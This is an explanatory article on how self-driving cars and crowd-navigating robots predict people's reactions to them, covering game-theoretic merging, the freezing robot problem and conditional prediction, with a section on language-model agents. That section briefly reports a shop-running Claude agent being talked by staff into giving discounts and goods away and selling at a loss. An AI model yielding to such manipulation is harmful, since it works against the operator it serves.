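# What self-driving research teaches about AI agents that must model other agents' reactions to them

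## What does it mean for a machine to model others' reactions to it?

Self-driving cars and other robots that move among people have to forecast what those people will do next. This is hard partly because people react to the robot. A driver slows down when a car pushes into the lane ahead, and a pedestrian stays on the kerb when an approaching van doesn't slow down. The forecast therefore depends on what the robot does, but the robot's software needs the forecast to decide what to do. Roboticists have worked on this problem for more than fifteen years, mostly with cars. AI agents built on language models now face a similar problem when they negotiate with people, take instructions from them or interact with other AI systems.

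The standard example is a self-driving car merging from a ramp into a line of slow traffic. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses the field's usual name for such a car, the ego vehicle, meaning the one vehicle whose behaviour the software controls. For machines in general the term is ego agent, and a counterpart is any person or AI system whose behaviour depends on what the ego agent does. Suppose the ego vehicle needs a 12 m gap, but the gap beside it is 8 m long and the cars at either end travel at the same speed. If the driver behind holds that speed, the gap stays at 8 m. If the driver slows by 1 m/s when the ego vehicle edges over, the gap grows by a metre every second and reaches 12 m after four seconds. In general the gap after t seconds is 8 + d·t metres, where d is how much slower the rear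 car goes than the front one. Whether the gap becomes long enough depends on d, which in turn depends on what the ego vehicle does.

These numbers are invented, but merging in real traffic is no easier. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) deals with traffic that moves at around 5 m/s, with gaps that can be under 2 m, so a merging car has to find a driver who is willing to slow down. At that speed, the car covers 20 m of ramp in four seconds. People still manage to merge. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) found that human drivers finished their merges about 5 to 7 m from the neighbouring cars, and that this distance was similar whether the other driver was courteous or rude.

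### Forecast first, or forecast for each plan

Most driving software forecasts first and plans second, an approach researchers call predict-then-plan. A prediction module uses the recent motion of surrounding cars to forecast their likely paths, and a planning module then searches for a path that keeps clear of them. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) defines the approach by how it handles forecasts: they ignore what the self-driving car intends to do, and the planner treats them as fixed. *INTERACT* (2026) still describes this order as predominant in modular driving systems, although *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports increasing efforts to make prediction and planning inform each other.

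In the merge, the prediction module detects a driver who has been keeping a steady speed and forecasts more of the same. The planner checks each moment of the next few seconds, finds an 8 m gap every time, and keeps the car on the ramp. With no car merging ahead, the driver behind continues at a steady speed, so the forecast would score perfectly against a recording of the traffic. But it accurately predicted what would happen if the ego vehicle did nothing, and the planner used it to judge what would happen if the car merged.

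A forecast can include probabilities and still ignore how the self-driving car affects other drivers. Many predictors output several possible futures, such as an 80% chance that another driver holds speed and a 20% chance that the driver yields. Planners that use these forecasts allow for uncertainty, as Mustafa and colleagues point out, but they leave out the car's own influence, so the odds stay at 80 to 20 whatever the car does. In dense traffic, this can leave the car stuck because every move looks unsafe, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

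An interaction-aware planner forecasts how the other driver would respond to each of several candidate plans. If the car stays on the ramp, the driver holds speed and the gap stays at 8 m. If it edges half a metre towards the lane, the driver probably slows by 1 m/s, and the gap is long enough four seconds later. If it cuts straight in, the driver has to brake hard and may not do so in time. The planner compares these outcomes and chooses to edge over. Roboticists call a forecast that depends on the planner's own plan a conditional prediction. Making these predictions reliable is hard enough to be a research subject of its own.

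Human drivers anticipate others' reactions without much thought. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car that starts nudging into the lane it wants so that the cars already there slow down. She complains that the industry commonly treats people as moving obstacles instead. Mustafa and colleagues describe how inching forward during a merge can also show whether a nearby driver will yield. For example, a gap that grows from 8 m to 9 m in the second after the autonomous car edges over suggests that the driver is yielding. If the gap is still 8 m, the car can straighten up, having lost very little, and try the next driver.

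### The merge as a game

To compare outcomes, a planner needs a number for each one. A reward function supplies it. Sadigh models a human driver's reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as the distance to the lane boundary and to other cars, and estimates the weights from how people drive in a simulator. For the merge, a crude version would be

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × closeness to other cars − w₃ × hard braking

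where a driver in a hurry has a large w₁ and a nervous one a large w₂. The four ways the merge can go might then come out as below. The values are made up for illustration. The first number in each cell is the ego vehicle's reward and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver behind yields | Driver behind holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle moves over** | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

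If both give way, a gap opens and the ego vehicle uses it a little late, so the outcome is tolerable for both. If neither gives way, they collide or nearly do.

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If the driver yields, the ego vehicle's best response is to move over, which earns it 3 instead of 2. If the driver holds speed, the ego vehicle's best response is to wait, which earns it 1 instead of −8.

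With these numbers, the two styles of planning lead to different choices. If the planner treats the forecast's 20% chance that the driver yields as fixed, moving over is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−8) = −5.8, while waiting is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the car waits. If the chance is 20% only when the car waits and 95% when it moves over, moving over is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−8) = 2.45, so the car goes, even though the rewards and the driver are the same. This choice depends heavily on the 95% estimate. If the true figure were 80%, moving over would be worth only 0.8, less than the 1.2 for waiting, and the car should have waited.

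The 95% is hard to pin down because the driver behind is forecasting too. Whether that driver yields depends on whether the ego vehicle seems intent on coming over regardless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject by this loop: one agent's best action depends on what she expects of others, and their best actions depend on what they expect of her. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, predict-then-plan answers the question "What can I do, given what is likely to happen?", whereas a rational player should ask how to respond to others who hold a belief about what she will do. Followed literally, this reasoning never ends. The car expects the driver to yield because the driver expects the car to come over because the car expects the driver to yield, and so on.

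Game theorists resolve this loop with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody does better by changing theirs alone. The merge has two obvious equilibria. Either the ego vehicle moves over and the driver yields, or the ego vehicle waits and the driver holds speed. In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise, each giving way with probability 0.9 and pressing on with probability 0.1. Against those odds, pressing on earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.9 and giving way earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so neither side has a reason to switch. This would work poorly on a motorway because, on average, both sides would press on in one of every hundred merges and both would give way in 81.

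A game with this pattern of rewards is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each side prefers that the other yield, and both do worst if neither does. The game has several equilibria, so neither driver can decide what to do from the equilibria alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that something has to lead all the players to expect the same one. On a road, that could be a give-way sign, a local custom of letting in every other car, or a car whose bumper is already across the line.

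Planning software can look for an equilibrium by letting the players revise their choices in turn. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of possible trajectories for every car and a probability for each trajectory. It then shifts each car's probabilities towards the trajectories that do best against what the others are currently expected to do, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Working through a simplified version by hand on the table above shows that the starting point may determine the result in a game of chicken. If we start with a driver who holds speed, the ego vehicle's best response is to wait, the driver's best response to that is to hold speed, and the procedure stops. If we start with an ego vehicle that moves over, the procedure stops just as quickly at the opposite outcome.

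The leader-follower game (also called a Stackelberg game, after an economist who studied firms that move first) fixes who goes first. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. If the ego vehicle leads, it picks the action a that maximises its own reward R(a, b(a)), where b(a) is the driver's best response to a. Moving over makes the driver yield, for a reward of 3, while waiting makes the driver hold speed, for a reward of 1, so the vehicle moves over. Sadigh's planners use an approximation of this game for a car's encounters with a human driver.

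The convenience depends on some large assumptions. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), lists them. The other driver is assumed to be rational and to treat the ego vehicle's plan as settled, and the ego vehicle is assumed to know what the other driver wants. Researchers also have no agreed rule for deciding who leads. Predict-then-plan is the same game with the roles swapped, because the person moves first and the car responds. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore classify such methods as "Human Leader". A planner can avoid assigning roles by treating both sides as adjusting to each other at every step, but Wang and colleagues report that these calculations are still hard to finish fast enough for a moving car.

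### Agents built on language models

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it choose its actions over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for an AI system with tools that allow it to act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* adds that agents pursue goals with a degree of autonomy and adapt to changing input. Unlike self-driving cars, these agents don't need a body, and most of them work in a chat window or a code repository.

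Some AI agents negotiate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running the company's language model, Claude, bought and sold employees' belongings over the office messaging system without going back to the owners for approval. One agent offered a worn folding bike at about $75. The buyer's agent mentioned the repairs the bike needed and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they closed at $65. The buyer's offer influenced the seller, just as the nudge influences the other driver in the merge. Had the buyer offered $45 and the seller still split the difference, the price would have been $60. But a seller might also decide that a buyer offering $45 isn't serious and look for someone else. A buyer's agent can't weigh these possibilities if it predicts the seller's price without considering the effect of its own offer.

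Agents also defer to their users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes stops mid-task to ask its user a question. Anthropic says the usual reasons include offering a choice between approaches and getting approval before acting. A user who reads the question may catch a mistake, but one who has already answered forty that morning may approve the next without reading it. How often the agent asks can therefore affect how carefully users answer.

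In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude-based agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where customers exploited it. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees talked Claudius into providing numerous discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. In a follow-up that December, Anthropic wrote that "mischievous" staff had goaded the agent into selling at a substantial loss. Customers had learned that Claudius would give way, much as a driver might learn that a certain make of car always brakes.

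A conversation between a language-model agent and its counterpart resembles the merge only in part. A car on a ramp has few moves available, and physics limits how far the driver behind can depart from a forecast in four seconds. A counterpart in a conversation can write anything, including lies, and may be another copy of the same model. No one has a short list of features that captures what a colleague wants in a negotiation, but a language-model agent can ask, which a car cannot do. The question is which findings about cars still hold for these agents, such as whether an agent gains by forecasting how its counterpart will react, or whether people take more advantage of a machine once they have learned that it yields.

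## Why does a cautious robot freeze in a crowd?

The freezing robot problem, which can leave a merging car stuck on its ramp, also affects robots that move among pedestrians. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described how such a robot stops or makes needless evasive moves once the crowd is complicated enough. They argued that forecasting each pedestrian more accurately, which most roboticists working on the problem were then trying to do, could never be enough.

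### Why better forecasts don't clear a path

A simple forecast extends each pedestrian's current speed and direction into the future, so small errors build up. If the robot's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed may be off by 0.2 m/s, its forecast of their position may be off by 0.2 m after one second and 1 m after five. To be safe five seconds ahead, the robot has to keep out of a band 2 m wide around that pedestrian. Two such bands can close off a corridor 3 m wide. If the planner looks far enough ahead, the uncertainty covers every path.

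To keep the robot from freezing, some researchers tried to improve its forecasts with more detailed models of how individual people walk. Others capped the forecasts' uncertainty, reasoning that the robot would get fresh observations before it came close to anyone. In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) accepts that better forecasts work in a sparse crowd but argues that even perfect forecasts of each person fail in a dense one.

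Suppose two people walk side by side down a corridor towards the robot. The gap between them is 0.6 m, the robot needs 0.8 m, and it can't fit between either person and the wall. A planner with exact forecasts of their undisturbed paths finds no route, because the gap stays at 0.6 m. But if each person shifts 0.1 m outwards, the gap becomes 0.8 m and the robot fits. People often make room for one another this way. In overhead footage that Trautman reproduces, pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder move apart once they notice someone coming the other way.

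Trautman also gives a general version of the argument. The planner chooses the robot's path, fᴿ, to minimise an expected cost:

J(fᴿ) = ∫ c(fᴿ, f¹, …, fⁿ) p(f¹, …, fⁿ | z) df

Here f¹ to fⁿ are the paths of the n people, z is the robot's observations, and p is the probability that the forecast gives to a set of paths. The cost c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. A perfect forecast puts all its probability on the paths that people will take, so J is c for those paths. As more people enter, they take up more of the floor, and the lowest cost the planner can achieve keeps rising. Uncertainty raises it further, because the forecast spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor.

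Trautman and Krause concluded that individual forecasts and their uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing. This is a bit strong, since uncertainty alone can stop a robot even when the crowd has room for it to pass. But removing the uncertainty doesn't help when there is no gap until someone makes room.

A later experiment also found little benefit from better forecasts. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a modern learned predictor on a real robot and had people walk around it in a lab. The predictor remained accurate in the real world, but the robot moved no more safely or efficiently than it did with constant-velocity forecasts.

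### Forecasting the robot along with the crowd

A cautious robot freezes because its planner ignores how the crowd will react to the robot. One way to account for those reactions is to use conditional predictions, which forecast how people will move given the robot's path. But Trautman warns against a version that predicts everyone will give way. Nothing would then stop the planner from driving the robot straight at people, and he calls such a robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

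Trautman and Krause instead treated the robot as one more member of the crowd. Their method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and here each curve is a path that someone might walk. The method first forecasts everyone separately, including the robot, whose destination it treats as an observation of where the path ends. It then multiplies these forecasts together with a term that penalises closeness:

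p(fᴿ, f | z₁:ₜ) = (1/Z) × ψ(fᴿ, f) × ∏ᵢ p(fⁱ | zⁱ₁:ₜ)

The left-hand side is the joint probability of the robot's path fᴿ and the people's paths f = (f¹, …, fⁿ), given all observations z up to the present time t. The product on the right runs over the robot and all n people, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The closeness term is

ψ = ∏ over pairs i, j ∏ over times τ from t to T [1 − α exp(−dᵢⱼ(τ)² / 2h²)]

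where dᵢⱼ(τ) is the distance between i and j at a future time τ, and T is the end of the forecast. The number h sets how far the penalty reaches and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong it is. Trautman set h to the closest that he had seen two pedestrians pass and α to between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the bracket is 0.01 for two people in the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times h. Since the brackets multiply, a single near-collision is enough to make a whole set of paths improbable.

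To choose a move, the planner finds the most probable set of paths for everyone together, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that set. Then the planner observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation. In the corridor, the calculation might look like this, with invented scores in which 1 is each person's or robot's most likely path:

| What happens | Individual forecasts (robot × person × person) | Closeness term | Product |
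|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes through, nobody shifts | 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Robot goes through, both shift 0.1 m | 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Robot backs out | 0.3 × 1 × 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The robot goes through because two small sidesteps are more probable than either a near-collision or a retreat. A real planner must compare far more than three possibilities, so it draws random paths from each individual forecast, combines them into sets and weights each set by ψ.

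Trautman first tried the method on ten episodes from overhead video of a busy university doorway in Zurich. He gave the planner the start and destination of a person who had crossed the crowd. Its paths averaged about 2% shorter than the pedestrians' paths. Paths from a predict-then-plan method averaged about 6% longer, because that planner usually went around the crowd. However, the people in the video had made room for another person, and nobody knew yet whether people would do the same for a robot.

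### The cafeteria study

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this at lunchtime in a Caltech cafeteria. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the software planned around the five most likely to collide with the robot. An operator followed a few metres behind and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision looked imminent. The team counted each stop as an unsafe run. In about three months, the team collected 488 runs with five steering methods.

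| Way of steering | What it expects of people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | They head for one of several likely destinations and ignore the robot | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, one destination per person | They and the robot make room for one another | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, several possible destinations | The same, with better individual forecasts | 108 | 21 (19%) |
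| Reactive: drive straight ahead, slow down or stop if a collision is likely | Their current motion continues for half a second | 80 | 0 |
| Human with a remote control | Left to the driver | 85 | 0 |

The predict-then-plan robot considered several possible destinations for each person, so it forecast individuals better than the simpler cooperative planner did. Its rate of unsafe runs was still more than twice as high. This is good evidence for the 2010 argument that modelling cooperation matters more than forecasting individuals well. The predict-then-plan robot often failed by creeping along the walls and hitting them because it couldn't steer precisely enough. The cooperative robots went into the middle of the crowd, and people moved aside.

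The reactive robot, the properly cautious one, was safe by design, but it froze in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre and set off only after they thinned out. The cooperative planner with several destinations took about as long as the human drivers at most densities. These times cover only completed runs, however, and even the predict-then-plan robot was reasonably quick in those, because it tended to finish when the crowd had left an opening.

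The headline result, a threefold improvement in safety, is probably overstated, because the best planner happened to do more of its runs in thin crowds. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the predict-then-plan robot, and failed at the same rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe instead of 19%. That is half the predict-then-plan robot's 63%, so the improvement is closer to twofold. This figure is rough, since some of the density groups have fewer than ten runs. Trautman was also the operator in every run, and he judged whether a collision looked imminent.

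The method also failed in the densest crowds. Trautman and colleagues say it performed comparably to human drivers at close to one person per square metre, but in the two densest groups of runs, the operator had to stop all five of the best planner's attempts.

### Other ways to unfreeze a robot

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to keep a robot out of places where it is likely to freeze. The system uses a depth camera to identify pedestrians who are getting closer to the robot and predicts where each will be a short time later. The smallest convex shape around those predicted positions is the potential freezing zone. If the robot is about to enter the zone and come too close to someone, it either turns just far enough to miss the zone or heads for the nearest pedestrian's current position. By the time it arrives, the pedestrian has moved on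 and the robot passes behind them.

In crowds of up to one person per square metre, Frozone doesn't rely on people to make room, but it does need free space to turn into. In denser crowds it switches to a separate learned controller. In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 m away and then stopped in front of it. Three other methods froze every time and Frozone never did. It did less well in a simulation with five pedestrians and local densities of up to one person per square metre, succeeding in 60% of attempts, the same as a standard reactive planner. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that no robot can always avoid freezing without human cooperation, and they note that people generally cooperated in their real-world tests. The cafeteria results also suggest that one person per square metre is an optimistic limit, because a robot whose planner assumed no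 cooperation was unsafe there more than half the time at densities as low as 0.3 people per square metre.

Other researchers kept the idea of cooperation but wanted to learn it from data. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) objected that the closeness term in interacting Gaussian processes is designed by hand and may not produce humanlike movement. They trained a model on recorded pedestrians to predict how people change speed and direction when others are nearby. Using it to steer a robot assumes that people react to a robot as they would to another pedestrian. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. The resulting controller doesn't explicitly forecast people's movements. It learns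 coordination through practice, so it depends on real crowds behaving roughly like whatever it practised with. *Winding Through* (2021) scores the robot's possible movements by how well they help it and a pedestrian get past each other. This is meant to prevent freezing, and also to keep the two from repeatedly stepping the same way.

In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) identified problems with his own earlier method. The closeness term treats every pair alike, although a person strolling with no particular aim will give way more easily than one hurrying to a door. Covering all the options by sampling is also impractical, because the number of samples needed grows as 2 to the power 2nT for n people and T time steps. Five people and ten steps give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. He proposed comparing families of paths instead, such as all the ways of passing someone on the left,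 which reduces the growth to 2ⁿ, or 32 for five people.

### What if people don't make room?

All the cooperative methods can fail because some people don't see the robot and others don't care. Trautman responds that observations eventually outweigh the assumption that people will cooperate. If the robot gets closer in the corridor and neither person has begun to shift, the forecast for each sidestep might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The middle row of the table then comes to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.05, well below the 0.29 for backing out, so the robot retreats, whereas a planner that simply assumed everyone would give way would have kept going.

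But the robot may get this evidence late. The cafeteria robot needed about half a second to stop from its top speed, during which a person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 0.65 m. That distance is manageable for a robot moving at 0.3 m/s. A faster or heavier machine would have to stop relying on people's cooperation at a much greater distance, which would bring back some of the caution the method was supposed to remove.

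The cooperation in the study also depended partly on the robot's appearance. The cafeteria robot started as a low base with a laptop and a camera on a single arm, and customers hardly noticed it once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. To make it more noticeable, the team added more camera arms to give it roughly the bulk of a human torso, then a head with a tablet for a face, and a sun hat.

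People who do see a robot may still get in its way. One customer noticed the cafeteria robot turning on the spot to find a clear path and kept stepping in front of it for fun. People may also learn to push in front of a machine that always stops. Two machines that each wait for the other to go first can deadlock, as language-model agents sometimes do.

Stopping can make cooperation harder. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places such as airports, describes one that stopped in some pedestrians' path when it could have kept going and been out of their way. They couldn't tell whether it was going or yielding, and eventually walked round it on both sides. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), which deals with guide robots for blind people, calls freezing an ongoing challenge. In *CoopUQ* (2026), a cooperative forecasting system controlled real robots indoors in 48 trials, with pedestrians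 who hadn't been told to avoid them. The success rate was 100% with one pedestrian and 88% with three. The robots that ran out of time did so mostly because they had slowed down or gone back and forth near people and furniture. Three pedestrians are too few to count as a crowd, and according to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations of learned navigation don't report controlled crowd densities, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over to denser crowds.

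The most direct test of the cooperation assumption found that people did little or nothing, on average, to avoid colliding with a robot. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance in Constrained Spaces* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people worked in pairs, building towers of blocks in a 3.5 m square while a robot moved among them. Half did this in Michigan with a slim 24.5 kg robot and half in Toulouse with a bulky one of about 227 kg. The researchers measured how much each side changed course to avoid a coming collision. Zero means no contribution, and a negative number means moving further into the other's way. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average the people there made collisions slightly more likely and left the robot to avoid them.

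The robot used five forecasting methods in turn, two of which accounted for cooperation. Neither of those two had a clear advantage over the simpler methods. People and the robot together got the most done when the robot ignored people completely, but this made people more uncomfortable than the better of the two cooperative methods did.

This doesn't refute the cafeteria study, because two people in that space is only 0.16 per square metre, much too sparse for the crowd itself to block every path, and their task kept taking them across the robot's route. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, but the two sites also differed in other ways, including the participants' ages. The experiment does undermine the idea that people will do half of the avoiding. The forecasting method that relied on equal cooperation was much less accurate in Michigan, where people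 cooperated least. A planner freezes if it assumes too little cooperation and drives at people if it assumes too much, so it has to estimate how far the particular person in front of it will give way.

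## How do self-driving systems predict what their own moves will cause?

To rely on other drivers' cooperation, a planner has to predict how they will react if the car edges over, brakes or waits. Some researchers infer these reactions from what the driver seems to want, while others learn them from recorded traffic or have simulated cars learn them by driving among one another. The evidence, nearly all from simulation, suggests that predicting reactions helps in merges and lane changes, though by less than one might expect, and that which plans the car considers matters at least as much.

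### Treating the other driver as a planner

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presented an early and influential method. It models the human driver as a planner too, and estimates the driver's reward weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the weights that would make the person's observed driving a sensible choice. If a driver keeps leaving long gaps where shorter ones would save time, the method gives a large weight to distance from other cars.

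The car then solves one optimisation problem inside another:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(s, u_R, u_H*(s, u_R))

u_H*(s, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(s, u_R, u_H)

Here s is the current state of the road, u_R is the car's plan for the next few seconds, and u_H is the human driver's plan. R_R is the car's reward and R_H is the driver's. This is the leader-follower game, with the car as leader and u_H* as the driver's best response.

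A small example with invented rewards shows what the nesting adds. Suppose the merging car moves over by m metres and the driver behind slows by d m/s. The driver's reward is 4md − d², so slowing is worth more the further over the car is, but it also has a cost. The driver's best response is d = 2m. The car's reward is 4d − 8m², because the gap grows by 4d metres in four seconds and moving over carries some risk. If the car treats d as fixed, moving over only costs it something, so it stays on the ramp. If it substitutes d = 2m, its reward becomes 8m − 8m², which is highest when it moves over by half a metre and the driver slows by 1 m/s. The difference is visible in the derivative of the car's reward:

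dR_R/dm = −16m + 4 × 2

The term −16m is the direct penalty for moving further over. The term 4 × 2, which predict-then-plan leaves out, is the benefit from the driver's reaction. The driver slows by 2 m/s for every metre the car moves, and each 1 m/s of slowing is worth 4 to the car.

The planner produced several behaviours that nobody had coded as signals, and the software had no explicit model of communication. It merged in front of a person to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes to get someone to switch to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. Backing up presumably worked because it gave the modelled driver more room, which made going first the better choice. A user study suggested that the planner could change people's driving in the intended ways, but it didn't show that the car drives better overall.

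The method also needs the right reward function for each driver, and a car can't see whether a driver is accommodating or stubborn. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), by the same team, has the car test how the driver reacts. The planner keeps a probability for each type of driver and scores moves higher if they will make the type clearer. Suppose the car starts at 50% for each type, and that accommodating drivers slow down 80% of the time when a car edges over, while stubborn ones do so 10% of the time. If the driver slows, the probability that they are accommodating rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%. If the driver doesn't slow, it falls to 18%. If the car stays on the ramp, both types hold their speed, so the probabilities stay at 50%. Mustafa and colleagues object that such planners typically rely on simple models of drivers, which can miss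 much of the variety in real driving.

### Forecasts that take the car's plan as an input

Researchers can also train a model to predict drivers' reactions directly from traffic recordings, without assuming that drivers maximise anything. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving car company Waymo, trained a neural network on 19 million recorded scenes, or about 18 years of driving. In 95% of training examples, the network receives the road layout, the last two seconds of everyone's movement and the path that one vehicle went on to take, and it learns to forecast how the surrounding vehicles will move over the next 15 seconds. In the other 5%, it doesn't get that path, so it also learns to make ordinary forecasts.

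Having both kinds of forecast from one network lets the team measure how much one driver's plan changes another's behaviour. For a plan a and another driver's possible paths b, the measure is

D(a) = Σ_b p(b | a) log [p(b | a) / p(b)]

where p(b) is the ordinary forecast and p(b | a) is the forecast given the plan. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the plan makes no difference to the forecast and grows as the two forecasts move apart. Averaging D(a) over all the plans that the first driver might follow gives the mutual information between the two drivers' futures, which Tolstaya's team uses as an interactivity score.

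In the earlier merge example, the driver behind has a 20% chance of yielding if the ego vehicle waits and a 95% chance if it moves over. If the ego vehicle moves over in one case out of five, the best forecast without knowing its plan is a 35% chance of yielding. If the forecaster learns that the car will move over, that chance rises to 95%, and D is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.35) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.65) ≈ 0.82. If the forecaster learns that it will wait, the chance drops to 20%, and D is only about 0.054. The interactivity score is therefore 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.054 ≈ 0.21. Two cars on opposite sides of a motorway would score close to zero.

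Tolstaya and colleagues found few high interactivity scores among almost nine million pairs of vehicles, so the score is useful for picking interactive scenes out of a large dataset. It can also help select which nearby vehicles a self-driving car should consider. When the team forecast the self-driving car's path using only a few of the surrounding vehicles, choosing them by interactivity score worked better than choosing the nearest ones for up to four vehicles, but worse for more than four.

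Giving the network another vehicle's actual future path reduced its average forecasting error by 10%, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m. Some improvement was to be expected, since the path revealed part of what happened. A planner needs forecasts for plans that nobody has driven yet, which is harder, and the network can't distinguish a driver who reacted to the other vehicle from one who slowed for the same traffic light.

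### Generating everyone's motion step by step

Newer systems forecast traffic a fraction of a second at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. *INTERACT* uses a traffic model called SMART, which divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts each road user's next piece from what everyone has done so far. To predict how traffic would respond to a manoeuvre, the planner uses SMART to predict everyone's next half-second, then replaces the self-driving car's predicted piece with the one from the manoeuvre. It repeats this until the forecast covers five seconds. If the self-driving car edges over in the first half-second, the simulated driver behind can start slowing in the next.

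The planner first generates candidate manoeuvres from the map. It draws paths from the car's current position to various points along its lane and the neighbouring lanes, and combines each path with five target speeds. Connecting to a nearer point in a neighbouring lane produces an earlier merge. The planner then picks five manoeuvres that differ as much as possible, beginning with the one that scores best, and runs one SMART forecast for each.

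Five fixed manoeuvres would be too crude, so the planner adjusts each one. It tries 24 variations of the steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, and draws another 24 around those, for ten rounds. It checks the resulting 1,200 trial plans against only five forecasts, because a single five-second forecast from SMART takes about 0.17 seconds and running one for every plan would take far too long. This shortcut assumes that drivers react to what the car seems to intend and hardly notice its exact path. A forecast for an early merge should therefore still hold if the car merges 20 cm further to the left.

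The assumption fails if the adjusted plan drifts too far from the manoeuvre in the forecast. The planner therefore maximises

J = S − λ × (average distance from the candidate manoeuvre, in metres)

where S is a score for safety, progress and comfort, and λ is usually 0.1. (The planner sets λ to zero for a manoeuvre that would lead to a collision in its own forecast, which leaves it free to find a way out.) When the developers removed the limit altogether, the car made 4.0 points more progress on a set of difficult scenes. But its score for keeping a safe time-to-collision, the time before two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on, fell by 6.3 points. The planner had found plans that looked safe only because the simulated drivers were still reacting to a different manoeuvre. A λ of 0.5 was too strict, costing 2.5 points of progress without making the car safer.

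Mustafa and colleagues also use SMART, but their planner draws several possible futures for each group of similar plans and updates each future's probability as the forecast unfolds. If the ego vehicle edges over in the forecast and the driver behind begins to slow, the futures in which that driver yields become more probable. Plans that reveal the driver's intentions early leave less uncertainty about a collision, so the planner tends to prefer them. It therefore probes other drivers without a separate reward for gathering information.

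### Learning reactions through self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple system that trains a single neural network to drive by having it practise against copies of itself (self-play). The system has no forecasting module. Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. They earn rewards for reaching their destinations and lose points for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Drivers can't see each other's destinations or weights, so each has to judge the others by how they move.

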